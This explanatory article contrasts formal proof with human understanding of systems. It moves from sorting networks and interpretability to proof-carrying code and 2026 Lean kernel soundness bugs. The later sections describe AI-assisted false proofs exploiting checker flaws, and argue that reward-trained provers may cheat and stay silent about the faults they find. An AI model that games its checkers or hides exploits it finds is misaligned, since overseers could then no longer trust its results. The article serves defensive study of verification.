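# Machine-checkable correctness versus human understanding of AI systems

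## What it means to prove a system correct, and what it means to understand it

A program, circuit or other system has machine-checkable correctness when there is a proof that it meets a written requirement and a computer can check that proof step by step. A person understands a system when they grasp how it works and why it behaves as it does. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. Computers now search for designs and proofs, and check the results faster than anyone could read them, so a system can have a valid proof that no person has followed. An engineer may also know a machine in full detail without having proved anything about it. The difference now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because the most capable AI systems come out of a training process that leaves their inner workings obscure, and some researchers hope to make such systems safe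 by proof without first explaining them.

Much of the vocabulary comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that a system meets its specification for every permitted input, including those nobody has tried. A specification is a precise statement, usually in formal logic, of what the system must and must not do. The implementation is what someone builds to meet it, such as a program's code or a circuit's layout. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which is either an agreed assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules.

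A trained neural network is an implementation whose rules nobody wrote. It is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training program runs the formula on examples, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Students in a first course on machine learning often write such a program, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. The program produces a long list of numbers, and the students cannot tell from reading them what rule the network follows.

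### Correctness as a relation

Sorting networks, which are not neural networks, are small enough to show most of the distinctions on a single page. A sorting network has a fixed number of channels, each carrying one value, and a fixed list of comparators. The comparator (i, j) compares the values on channels i and j and puts the smaller on channel i and the larger on channel j. One network for sorting four values consists of the comparators (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4) and (2,3), in that order. The table shows two example inputs passing through it.

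| After comparator | Input 4, 2, 3, 1 | Input 0, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| (1,2) | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| (3,4) | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| (1,3) | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| (2,4) | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| (2,3) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same values as the input. Without the second requirement, a device that always output four zeros would pass. Comparators meet this requirement automatically because they only exchange values.

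Let C(x) be the output of a system C on the input x, and let φ(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for x. Then C is correct with respect to φ when φ(x, C(x)) holds for every permitted x. A system is therefore correct or incorrect only relative to a specification. The same five comparators, for example, are correct for ascending order but incorrect for descending order. The definition does not depend on who built C, whether anyone can explain it, or whether φ is what the customer wanted.

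### Why sixteen inputs settle the matter

A four-channel network can receive infinitely many different inputs, so testing them one by one can't prove it correct. But a comparator's action depends only on which of two values is larger, so it is enough to check the 24 possible orderings of four different values. A theorem called the 0-1 principle reduces the number further. *New Bounds on Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) states that a comparator network sorts every input if and only if it sorts every input made up of zeros and ones. Four channels have 2⁴ = 16 such inputs.

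The proof is short. Suppose a function f never reverses an order, so that x ≤ y guarantees f(x) ≤ f(y). Applying f before a comparator gives the same result as applying it afterwards, because the smaller of f(x) and f(y) is f of the smaller of x and y. The same is therefore true of a whole list of comparators. Suppose also that a network fails on some input, so that its output has a value a directly before a smaller value b. Let f turn every value below a into 0 and every other value into 1. If f is applied to the original input, the network's output will have a 1 directly before a 0. So a network that fails on any input also fails on some input of zeros and ones.

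Removing the last comparator illustrates the theorem. The table's next-to-last row becomes the final output, so 4, 2, 3, 1 comes out as 1, 3, 2, 4, with 3 before 2. Replacing every value below 3 with 0 and the rest with 1 turns the input into 1, 0, 1, 0, which the shortened network outputs as 0, 1, 0, 1. The input 0, 1, 0, 1 also stays unsorted because it passes through the four remaining comparators unchanged. The shortened network fails on four of the sixteen inputs of 0s and 1s (0,1,0,1; 0,1,1,0; 1,0,0,1; 1,0,1,0) and sorts the other twelve, so a tester who tried only those twelve would find no fault.

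With four channels, the principle only reduces the number of checks from 24, one for each ordering, to 16. With sixteen channels, it reduces the number from 16! (about 2.1 × 10¹³) to 2¹⁶ (65,536). At a million checks a second, the sixteen-channel case then takes less than a tenth of a second instead of about eight months.

### Networks from blind search

The sixteen checks are the same whether a designer reasoned out the five comparators or a program shuffled comparators at random until something worked. In 1995 Hugues Juillé found the smallest known network for 13 inputs by simulating evolution on a computer. Checking 8,192 inputs settles whether it sorts, and the same checks would apply to a network with a textbook derivation. New records still come from search. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) cut the number of parallel layers needed for 27 and 28 channels from 14 to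 13. Its search was only partly blind, because it used a human idea and considered only mirror-symmetric networks.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a later experiment in which AI agents chose to try to beat the record for 31 inputs, a network of 180 comparators. Their programs started from the record network and replaced, swapped, moved, inserted and deleted comparators, but none produced a working network of 179. A separate program did confirm that the 180-comparator network sorts all 2³¹ inputs of zeros and ones, a little over two billion. The same program would have accepted a working network of 179 without anyone having to explain why it worked.

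Less direct claims need a program that checks a proof. One example is the claim that no network with only 24 comparators can sort nine inputs. No list of test inputs can establish this, because the claim concerns all possible networks. *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (2014) proves it with a large computer search that discards redundant candidates and logs a justification for each one. A small independent program then checked the log in just over six hours and confirmed that every discarded candidate was rightly discarded and that the search had missed none. Readers who distrust the search program can therefore rely on the small one.

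All of this easily obtained certainty about particular networks rests on the 0-1 principle. Under this principle, any network that fails to sort some input also fails to sort an input made up only of zeros and ones. Théry (2022), in *A Formalisation of Algorithms for Sorting Network*, proved the principle in both directions in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a form that lets a machine check every step. Anyone can now rely on the principle without following its proof. But finding the principle took human understanding, and a person still has to recognise that the formal statement in Rocq matches what everyone means by sorting.

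Each additional channel doubles the number of checks the principle requires, so a network with 1,024 channels would need 2¹⁰²⁴ of them, a number with 309 digits. Proving such a network correct takes more understanding than the principle provides. Théry does it for the bitonic sorter, whose main part is a layer of comparators that links each channel in the upper half with its counterpart in the lower half. If the incoming zeros and ones change value at most twice along the channels, this layer leaves one half constant (all zeros on top or all ones below), while the other half again changes value at most twice. Repeating the step on the halves, then on the quarters and so on, sorts everything. To produce a suitable input, the network first sorts the two halves separately and reverses the order of one of them. The theorem covers every network of this design with 2ᵐ channels and gives its depth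 as m(m+1)/2 layers, which is 55 layers for 1,024 channels. A reader can follow the steps that the machine checks in this proof to see why the design works, which isn't possible with the two-billion-case check of the 31-input network.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Someone who has memorised that a network of five comparators can sort four inputs knows a fact about it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that understanding *why* something is so takes more than knowing the fact, or even knowing the reason for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists the six abilities she requires. In this example, the network sorts because comparators (1,2) and (3,4) order each pair, (1,3) then brings the smallest value to channel 1, (2,4) brings the largest to channel 4, and (2,3) orders the remaining two. A person who understands why the network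 sorts can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also conclude that the network sorts when told the reason, and come up with the reason when told that it sorts. The final two abilities are doing the same in similar cases, where the fact and the reason are different.

Rote learning fails in similar cases. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) shows a four-channel network that contains the same five comparators and a sixth, (1,4), after the second. Both versions pass the sixteen checks. Someone who has grasped q can tell at once that the extra comparator is unnecessary, because the smallest and largest values reach the outer channels without it, and that dropping (2,3) could leave the middle pair out of order. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that grasping a system means being able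 to work out how changing one part would or would not affect the rest.

Brute-force checking can imitate this ability up to a point. In the 31-input experiment, one of the AI agents removed each of the 180 comparators in turn and found that none of the shortened networks sorts. It correctly predicted the effect of 180 changes, but by rerunning the test rather than from any reason. Hills's account handles this case well because she requires the ability to draw the conclusion *from the reason*. If understanding required only correct predictions, the test program would count as having it.

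Some philosophers deny that understanding depends on abilities. Paulina Sliwa holds that knowing the relevant propositions is enough. Christoph Kelp imagines an all-knowing being that never draws an inference or makes a prediction, and thinks it would still understand everything. Whoever is right, the ability view has an advantage for questions about machines because abilities can be tested. One can ask an engineer what would happen if a component failed, then compare her answer with what does happen.

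Hills allows that people have these abilities in different degrees, and we normally say that one person understands a subject better than another. Philosophers disagree about how much error is compatible with understanding a subject. Catherine Elgin would credit a child who thinks that humans descended from apes with some understanding of evolution, while Jonathan Kvanvig requires at least the central beliefs to be true. There is far more agreement that understanding why something is true requires it to be true. Nobody can understand why the four-comparator network sorts every input, however fluent the explanation, because it fails on some inputs. So if someone understands why a system meets its specification, the system does meet it. But a mistaken explanation can seem just as good to the person who holds it, which is one reason to want a proof as well.

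Engineers also need to notice when a system no longer suits its purpose, which hardly comes up with a sorting network. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) started from the fact that programs have to change as the demands on them change. He concluded that the main product of programming is the programmers' theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, and that the program text is secondary.

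*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as *less* at risk. This matched the data, because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. The prediction was accurate, but only someone who knew why these patients' risk was low could see that it was the wrong basis for that decision.

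### Opacity, and the senses of interpretability

Philosophers of science came to study opacity, the opposite of understanding, through computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on who is trying to understand the process. Anyone can work through sixteen checks, but two billion, at one per second, would take more than 60 years without sleep.

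Whether a process is opaque depends heavily on what counts as a relevant element, and Humphreys grants that a step one mathematician regards as part of a proof may be too trivial for another to mention. *Grounds for trust* (2019) takes the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all of them. (A proof is surveyable when a person can follow it from beginning to end.) *Opacity thought through* ties opacity to how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. A bitonic sorter with 1,024 lines is opaque on the first reading but not on the second, because nobody could survey the operation of its 28,160 comparators one by one, yet a paragraph is enough to explain why its outputs are sorted. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which matches what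 Hills says about the abilities a person lacks when a process is opaque to them.

Understanding a trained model is usually called interpretability, and Lipton complains that people use the word for several different things without saying which. One is simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and step to have an intuitive meaning. A third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Lipton treats post-hoc explanations, such as captions, heat maps and comparisons with similar cases, as a separate category, because they may be informative without showing how the model works. They may also mislead, and Lipton warns that optimising them to satisfy an audience can produce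 plausible but false explanations.

The four-input network is simulatable and decomposable. The 31-input record is decomposable only in a limited sense, because each comparator has a clear function but no obvious role in the whole. Lipton observes that even a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, stops being simulatable once it has enough inputs. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

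Researchers disagree about where training itself falls on this scale. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* calls the training procedure transparent and confines the opacity to the trained result. Lipton says of the same procedures that "we don't understand how they work". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) examines the later views of Humphreys, who also holds that nobody knows the relevant details of how the weights are updated. Most of the disagreement disappears once we specify what is supposed to be understood. Any competent student can state the rule that changes the weights, but it is a different and much harder problem to explain why applying that rule millions of times to a certain body of data produces weights that work well on new cases.

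### Three things to understand, and four kinds of system

For any system, it helps to ask what exactly is supposed to be understood. A person can understand the specification, the artefact (the implemented thing itself), or the reason why the artefact meets the specification. The specification of Juillé's 13-input network is easy to understand, and anyone with a pencil can trace an input through the artefact, but the reason why it works is missing. Passing all 8,192 checks is an excellent reason to believe that the network sorts, but it does not identify anything in the arrangement of the comparators that makes it sort. By contrast, a reader can understand why the 1,024-line bitonic sorter works without ever having seen the list of comparators. In the pneumonia case, a hospital that used the model for triage would have misunderstood the specification, taking a correct estimate of who dies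 *under present treatment* for an estimate of who needs treatment.

A system can be proved correct, understood, both, or neither. Théry's bitonic sorter is both proved and understood, and so is the four-input network once somebody has run the sixteen checks and followed the argument about the outer channels.

Credit scoring is close to an example of a system that people understand but have not verified. Lipton reports that FICO, an American company whose scores lenders use to judge borrowers, builds its models with logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum into a probability, and that it gives interpretability as a motive. The inputs include the debt ratio and the number of late payments. The builders of such a model can say what each input contributes, but they cannot prove that a higher score means a better chance of repayment, because that depends on what borrowers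 do. Because they understand the model, they can see how that relation might fail. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises her score without changing her ability to repay.

A newly trained large neural network has ordinarily been neither proved correct nor understood. Its makers have tested it by measuring its error on examples, but they have no complete specification to prove it against. They also cannot tell why it answers as it does by reading its weights. Interpretability research tries to explain this.

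Some systems have a proof but no explanation, and Juillé's network is a small, harmless example. A system can also lose its explanation over time. Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. If such a program had a proof of correctness, the proof would still be valid. A new team could rerun the checker in an afternoon, but it would have to rebuild the theory before it could safely decide what to change.

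## Checking a proof without trusting or understanding its author

A team that inherits a program and its proof can rerun the checker without knowing anything about the people who wrote them. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses this fact to let an operating system safely run a stranger's machine code inside its own memory. In this scheme, called proof-carrying code, the stranger attaches a proof that the code obeys the operating system's safety rules. The operating system checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed. It needs neither the sender's identity nor a cryptographic signature.

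### Proof-carrying code, step by step

The recipient first publishes a safety policy with three parts: a procedure that turns any submitted program into a logical formula, called its verification condition; the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use; and a precondition, which lists what the recipient guarantees when it starts the code. If the verification condition is true, the program cannot break the safety rules on any run that starts as the precondition describes.

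Necula and Lee's example is a table that an operating system keeps about its users. Each entry has two words of memory, a tag and a data word 8 bytes after it. A user's code may read both words of its own entry, may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and may not read or change anyone else's entry. Before starting the code, the operating system puts the address of the entry in r0, one of the processor's registers (its internal storage slots). The precondition is therefore that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable addresses, and that r0 + 8 is writable if the word at r0 is not zero.

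The program below adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. M[a] stands for the content of memory at address a. The recipient computes the verification condition by working upwards from the last instruction, which requires nothing. An instruction that writes to memory adds the requirement that the address be writable, and one that reads from memory adds that it be readable. When an instruction changes a register, the recipient replaces that register with the expression for its new value in all the requirements gathered so far.

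| | Instruction | What must hold before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 readable; r0 + 8 − 8 readable; if M[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0, r0 + 8 writable |
| 2 | r0 := M[r0 + 8] | r0 + 8 readable; r1 − 8 readable; if M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, r1 writable |
| 3 | r2 := M[r1 − 8] | r1 − 8 readable; if M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, r1 writable |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0, r1 writable |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to 7 | if r2 ≠ 0, r1 writable |
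| 6 | M[r1] := r0 | r1 writable |
| 7 | return | nothing |

The supplier has to prove that the precondition implies the top row. The only step that needs thought is showing that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Machine numbers wrap round at 2⁶⁴, so the policy's axiom allows this step only if r0 holds a valid register value, which the precondition also guarantees. Once r0 replaces r0 + 8 − 8, all three requirements appear unchanged in the precondition. Necula and Lee had deliberately written the program in a roundabout way, fetching the tag through r1 and reusing r0 for the data, but their prover still found the proof automatically.

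The supplier sends the program and the proof in one file. The recipient recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the proof proves exactly that formula. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and ran in 1.4 milliseconds. Once the proof passes, the code runs without any checks on its memory accesses.

Suppose someone deletes instruction 5 in transit. The top row then requires r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. The precondition does not imply this, so the check fails. If someone instead changes the 1 in instruction 4 to a 2, the verification condition stays the same, because r0 does not appear in any requirement further down, and the old proof still passes. The altered program no longer does what its author intended, but it is exactly as safe as the original under this policy, which only concerns which memory the code touches.

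### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small routines that examine each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. A filter runs inside the operating system on every packet, so it needs to be safe and fast. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which guarantees that the filter finishes.

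They wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language for a 175-megahertz DEC Alpha workstation. The shortest had 8 instructions, came in a 385-byte file with its proof, and took 0.78 milliseconds to check. The longest had 47 instructions, came in a 1,024-byte file, and took 2.35 milliseconds. They then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network and compared them with three other ways of running untrusted code safely.

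The BSD Packet Filter, the standard method, interprets the filter one instruction at a time and tests each memory access. It was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. Software fault isolation inserts tests into the machine code before memory operations. *Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 paper by Necula that develops the proof-carrying method further, reports that the proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation and about twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of the programming language Modula-3.

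The other methods take much less time to start, so a proof-carrying filter has to run for a while before its speed makes up for the time spent checking the proof. The filter that selects packets by destination port reached that point after 1,200 packets when compared with the interpreter, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with fault isolation. The network carried roughly 1,000 packets a second, so this took between about one second and half a minute.

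These programs were tiny and had no loops, and the policy covered little more than memory. The experiment still shows that a recipient can get a guarantee about code from an unknown source without reading the code, and that the guarantee can take less computing time than the usual precautions. It doesn't show how often suppliers could produce the proofs, and Necula and Lee called producing them one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

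### Why checking is cheap and finding is not

Their own prover, which they described as a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof for a filter, and the recipient could check that proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The prover sometimes got stuck, and the programmer then had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic.

Checking a proof takes less work than finding one because the proof records the choices that a prover has to discover. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps, and a prover may have to explore many of them. A checker only has to examine the twenty steps in the proof. In general, the gap between the two has no limit. Checking a given proof always finishes, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic Necula and Lee used), whether it has a proof.

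Loops are the usual difficulty in proving things about programs, because a program may go round a loop any number of times. The prover needs an invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass. Necula's 1997 paper includes a hand-optimised routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a well-formed list and another holds an integer. Once the supplier has written this down, the recipient only has to check that it holds when the loop begins and that each pass preserves it. Necula had simple rules for finding the invariant in this example, but he called the general problem very difficult and the main reason why certifying programs is hard. The supplier can use lengthy analysis, human help or brute-force search to find an invariant without adding to the recipient's work. Necula also suggested having compilers produce a proof while they translate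 the program, so that nobody has to look for one afterwards.

The time needed to check a proof grows with its length and the calculations it contains. The log that established the minimum for nine-input sorting networks took over six hours to check. A hostile supplier could also submit a short proof that requires an enormous calculation.

### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

A recipient of proof-carrying code still has to trust a base of components and assumptions, including the safety policy, the program that generates verification conditions, the checker, and the assumption that the processor behaves as the policy describes. A mistake in the condition generator, for example, would make the supplier prove the wrong formula and the recipient check it. Later researchers tried to shrink this trusted base. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes its own system as needing fewer than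 2,700 lines of trusted code, about a tenth of what other proof-carrying systems needed.

The idea of a small checker predates proof-carrying code. Around 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail for a computer to check them. The logician Henk Barendregt later named the de Bruijn criterion after him. It requires a proof assistant to record each proof in full, in a form that a small, independent program can check. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk describe a division of labour in which people supply definitions, algorithms and proofs and the machine does the checking. They write, in a definition quoted in Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), that the proof may run to several megabytes but the program only has to check whether it always follows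 a small number of logical rules. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can therefore write another checker, as Necula and Lee invited their own readers to do.

In the 1970s, Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF introduced a design for proof assistants that keeps no proofs. Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, explains the design in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025). The system has a special data type for theorems, and the programming language, ML, ensures that only one protected module can create values of that type. The module's operations correspond to the rules of the logic. For instance, one takes the theorems "if P then Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". A user can write a search program of any length and quality, and the worst it can do is fail to find a proof. Paulson's *Computational Logic* (2017) also notes that users'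 code does not compromise correctness.

In both designs, a small kernel determines what counts as proved, so the rest of the system can be full of mistakes. An LCF-style system keeps the theorem and can discard the steps of the proof, which saved scarce memory in the 1970s. But unless someone has added a way to record those steps, a doubter has no proof to run through a second checker. The guarantee also depends on ML's protection of the kernel module. A system that meets the de Bruijn criterion has to store large proofs, but anyone can check them with other software on another machine.

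Lean and Rocq, two widely used proof assistants, keep proofs as data in this way. Lean also lets users write metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can change almost any part of that work. A metaprogram can interfere with a kernel running in the same process. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called Comparator, which exports the finished proof as plain data, confirms that it proves the intended statement, and has a kernel check it separately.

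### An AI system as the prover

Necula and Lee already assumed that a supplier might be malicious. But for most of their history, proof assistants were used by people who wanted correct proofs, so a soundness bug that nobody would hit by accident did little harm. Strong AI provers changed this because they can produce large numbers of proofs, and training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards a proof that passes because the checker is faulty.

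In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (February 2026), Stérin reported experiments that he and Yannick Forster ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With no human input beyond the prompt, the model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof about the fourth busy beaver number, which concerns how long a very small computer program can run before it stops. About 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals.

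A model that is good at finding proofs may also be good at finding faults in proof checkers. The clearest sign of such a fault is an accepted proof of False, the statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, so a prover that can get a checker to accept one such proof can get it to accept a proof of anything. Besides its official kernel, Lean has independent checkers that may catch what the kernel misses. They include nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself.

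Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (22 July 2026) describe a soundness bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator was unaffected. A more serious bug followed three days later.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

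The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have failed to prove or refute it for almost a century. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

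*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, contains extracts from the developers' account of the bug. It involved inductive types, which define data by listing the ways to build it. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by a list. When one such definition sits inside another, Lean's kernel constructs an auxiliary definition. The kernel dropped some arguments during that construction and never checked them. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the mistake, but a metaprogram could send the definition directly to the kernel. The rules of Lean's logic were sound, but the kernel had failed to enforce one of them.

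Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel skipped. But its old version had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name in another kind of expression, and the false proof was built to pass there too. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types was ported from the official code. Comparator gave no protection because the faulty definition survived the export.

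On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour. In the notes for Lean 4.32.2, released the same day, they urged people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before the report, so anyone running the current version would have caught the false proof, and a second checker did work in principle. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

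Paulson responded that month in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He wrote that he was not gloating, since researchers had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another the next day. The question in his title applies directly to the bug. In Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel builds inductive types from simpler definitions. The kernel checks every resulting theorem, so a mistake in that code normally makes a construction fail rather than letting a false theorem pass. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, which gives users direct support for a convenient feature but puts complicated code in the one place where a mistake can make the system accept a false theorem.

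### The flaws of August and September

The Collatz episode led to a wider search. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list twelve kernel changes, some to fix soundness bugs and others as extra precautions. Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August with more changes. Its release notes credit Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, with finding one of the bugs and supplying a test for another.

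One of the flaws fixed in 4.33.1 also affected nanoda, a separate program written in a different language, which accepted the same bogus proof. Lean treats propositions differently from ordinary data, so the kernel must often check whether a term is a proposition. When this calculation got stuck, the routine returned "no" instead of rejecting the term as malformed, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard. The routine now either reaches a proper answer or rejects the term. The developers then found and repaired an old copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel. They believe that lean4lean did not have the flaw.

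The table lists this flaw with others from the same months. Several were below or outside the kernel, in software that a person checking a proof may not know about.

| Where the fault lay | What went wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel (July) | Arguments that disappeared during processing went unchecked | Current nanoda, but not lean4lean at the time |
| Official kernel (August) | A stuck calculation counted as "not a proposition" | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda at the time |
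| Official kernel (August) | Stored answers made an equality test depend on the order of earlier questions | Nanoda |
| Lean's runtime system (August) | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free | Nanoda |
| GMP, an arithmetic library | Versions before 6.3.0 could give wrong results in rare cases | Kernels that do not use GMP |
| Compiled library code (September) | A function's compiled version disagreed with its logical definition | A list of the axioms the proof uses |

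The last row comes from Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The security company used GPT-5.6 to find the fault, then exploited the fault to produce a mock proof of the theorem. The fault was not in the kernel. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but this adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean records the choice as an extra axiom, which readers will see if they check which axioms the proof depends on, but will miss if they check only that Lean accepted the file.

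### When a second checker adds confidence

Suppose a proof is as likely to be bad as good, and that each of two checkers accepts every good proof and, wrongly, one bad proof in 1,000. If one checker accepts the proof, the odds that it is good are 1,000 to 1. To find the odds after both have accepted it, let A and B be the events that the first and the second checker accept a bad proof. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

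where P(B | A) is the probability that the second checker accepts a bad proof that the first has accepted. If the errors are independent, this is still 1 in 1,000. Both checkers then accept one bad proof in a million, and the odds rise to 1,000,000 to 1. If the second checker accepts one in ten of the bad proofs that get past the first, the odds are only 10,000 to 1. If it is an exact port of the first, P(B | A) is 1 and its agreement adds nothing.

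In July, Lean4lean was close to this last case for nested inductive types. The August flaw in nanoda is more worrying because two separately written programs can share a mistake when both programmers follow the same informal account of the rules, or when a case is easy for both to overlook.

Even independent errors give less protection against a prover that searches for a bad proof that passes. One in a million is the chance that a single bad proof, picked at random, passes. A prover that tries a million such proofs and submits any that passes has a 63% chance of success, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63. With ten million attempts, success is almost certain.

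A capable prover can look for a flaw in each checker instead of relying on luck, then combine the flaws in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did with two unrelated bugs. The risk then depends on whether each checker has a flaw the prover can find, and hardly at all on how rarely an ordinary bad proof would trigger it. If each checker independently has a one-half chance of having such a flaw, the probability that they all do is 1/4 for two checkers and 1/32 for five. More checkers still help, and some flaws may be impossible to combine, but the gain is far smaller than the millionfold odds suggested. These events are not independent either, because a better model is more likely to find a flaw in every checker.

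### Making the checkers harder to fool

One reply is to write more kernels independently of one another. Lean's developers run a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, that tests checkers on both good and bad proofs. A copy of Lean's *Checker "kiota"* from late November 2026 shows the results for a kernel written from scratch in Rust. It accepted 147 of 150 good proofs, rejected 95 of 97 bad ones, and gave no verdict on the other five. It also checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 37 minutes. Some tests have names that match the summer's flaws, such as "nested-unused-param" and "proj-of-stuck-prop". Passing these tests is good evidence against those known mistakes, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that nobody has thought to test.

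The site has no fixed expected answer for another 30 tests. Lean has no complete written definition of its logic separate from what its kernel accepts, so when two kernels disagree, it can be unclear whether either is wrong. Breitner's lean-inductive-models instead translates complicated inductive types into simpler ones, which a simpler checker can then examine. It caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built on the equality flaw.

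Another reply is to prove the checker correct. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a checker with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, and he published the Collatz disproof as part of the launch of a company that uses Candle. Mario Carneiro and others are working on a similar proof for lean4lean, but nested inductive types, where the July bug was, are among the last parts without a proof. A verified checker still depends on the hardware, on a correct statement of the rules, and on whatever checked its proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's also cannot prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean can show that a Lean kernel follows Lean's rules, but showing that those rules never lead to False requires a further assumption.

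Fast repair limits the damage from the bugs that remain. The developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. They merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it, but the remaining mismatch took five days. If proofs are stored, anyone can run them through the repaired kernel to find out which ones depended on the bug. But repair starts only when somebody reports a fault. An AI system that learned during training to exploit a fault would have no reason to report it, and the system's developers might see only a rising success rate.

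People can also inspect a suspicious proof, and in 2026 two specialists on the forum LessWrong bet $256 on how well that would work. The bet was on whether, within a year, someone would publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passed Comparator but had a flaw that went unnoticed for at least 48 hours, despite examination by two or more experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement proved.

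A formal-methods researcher with a background in security expects this to happen. He argues that companies will train models heavily on theorem proving because the reward is so easy to check, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. His opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms, also expects AI systems to find and exploit further bugs, but thinks experts will notice. Cheating in Lean takes unusual operations, which people can search for, and the exported proof is inert data that they can examine in many ways. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code.

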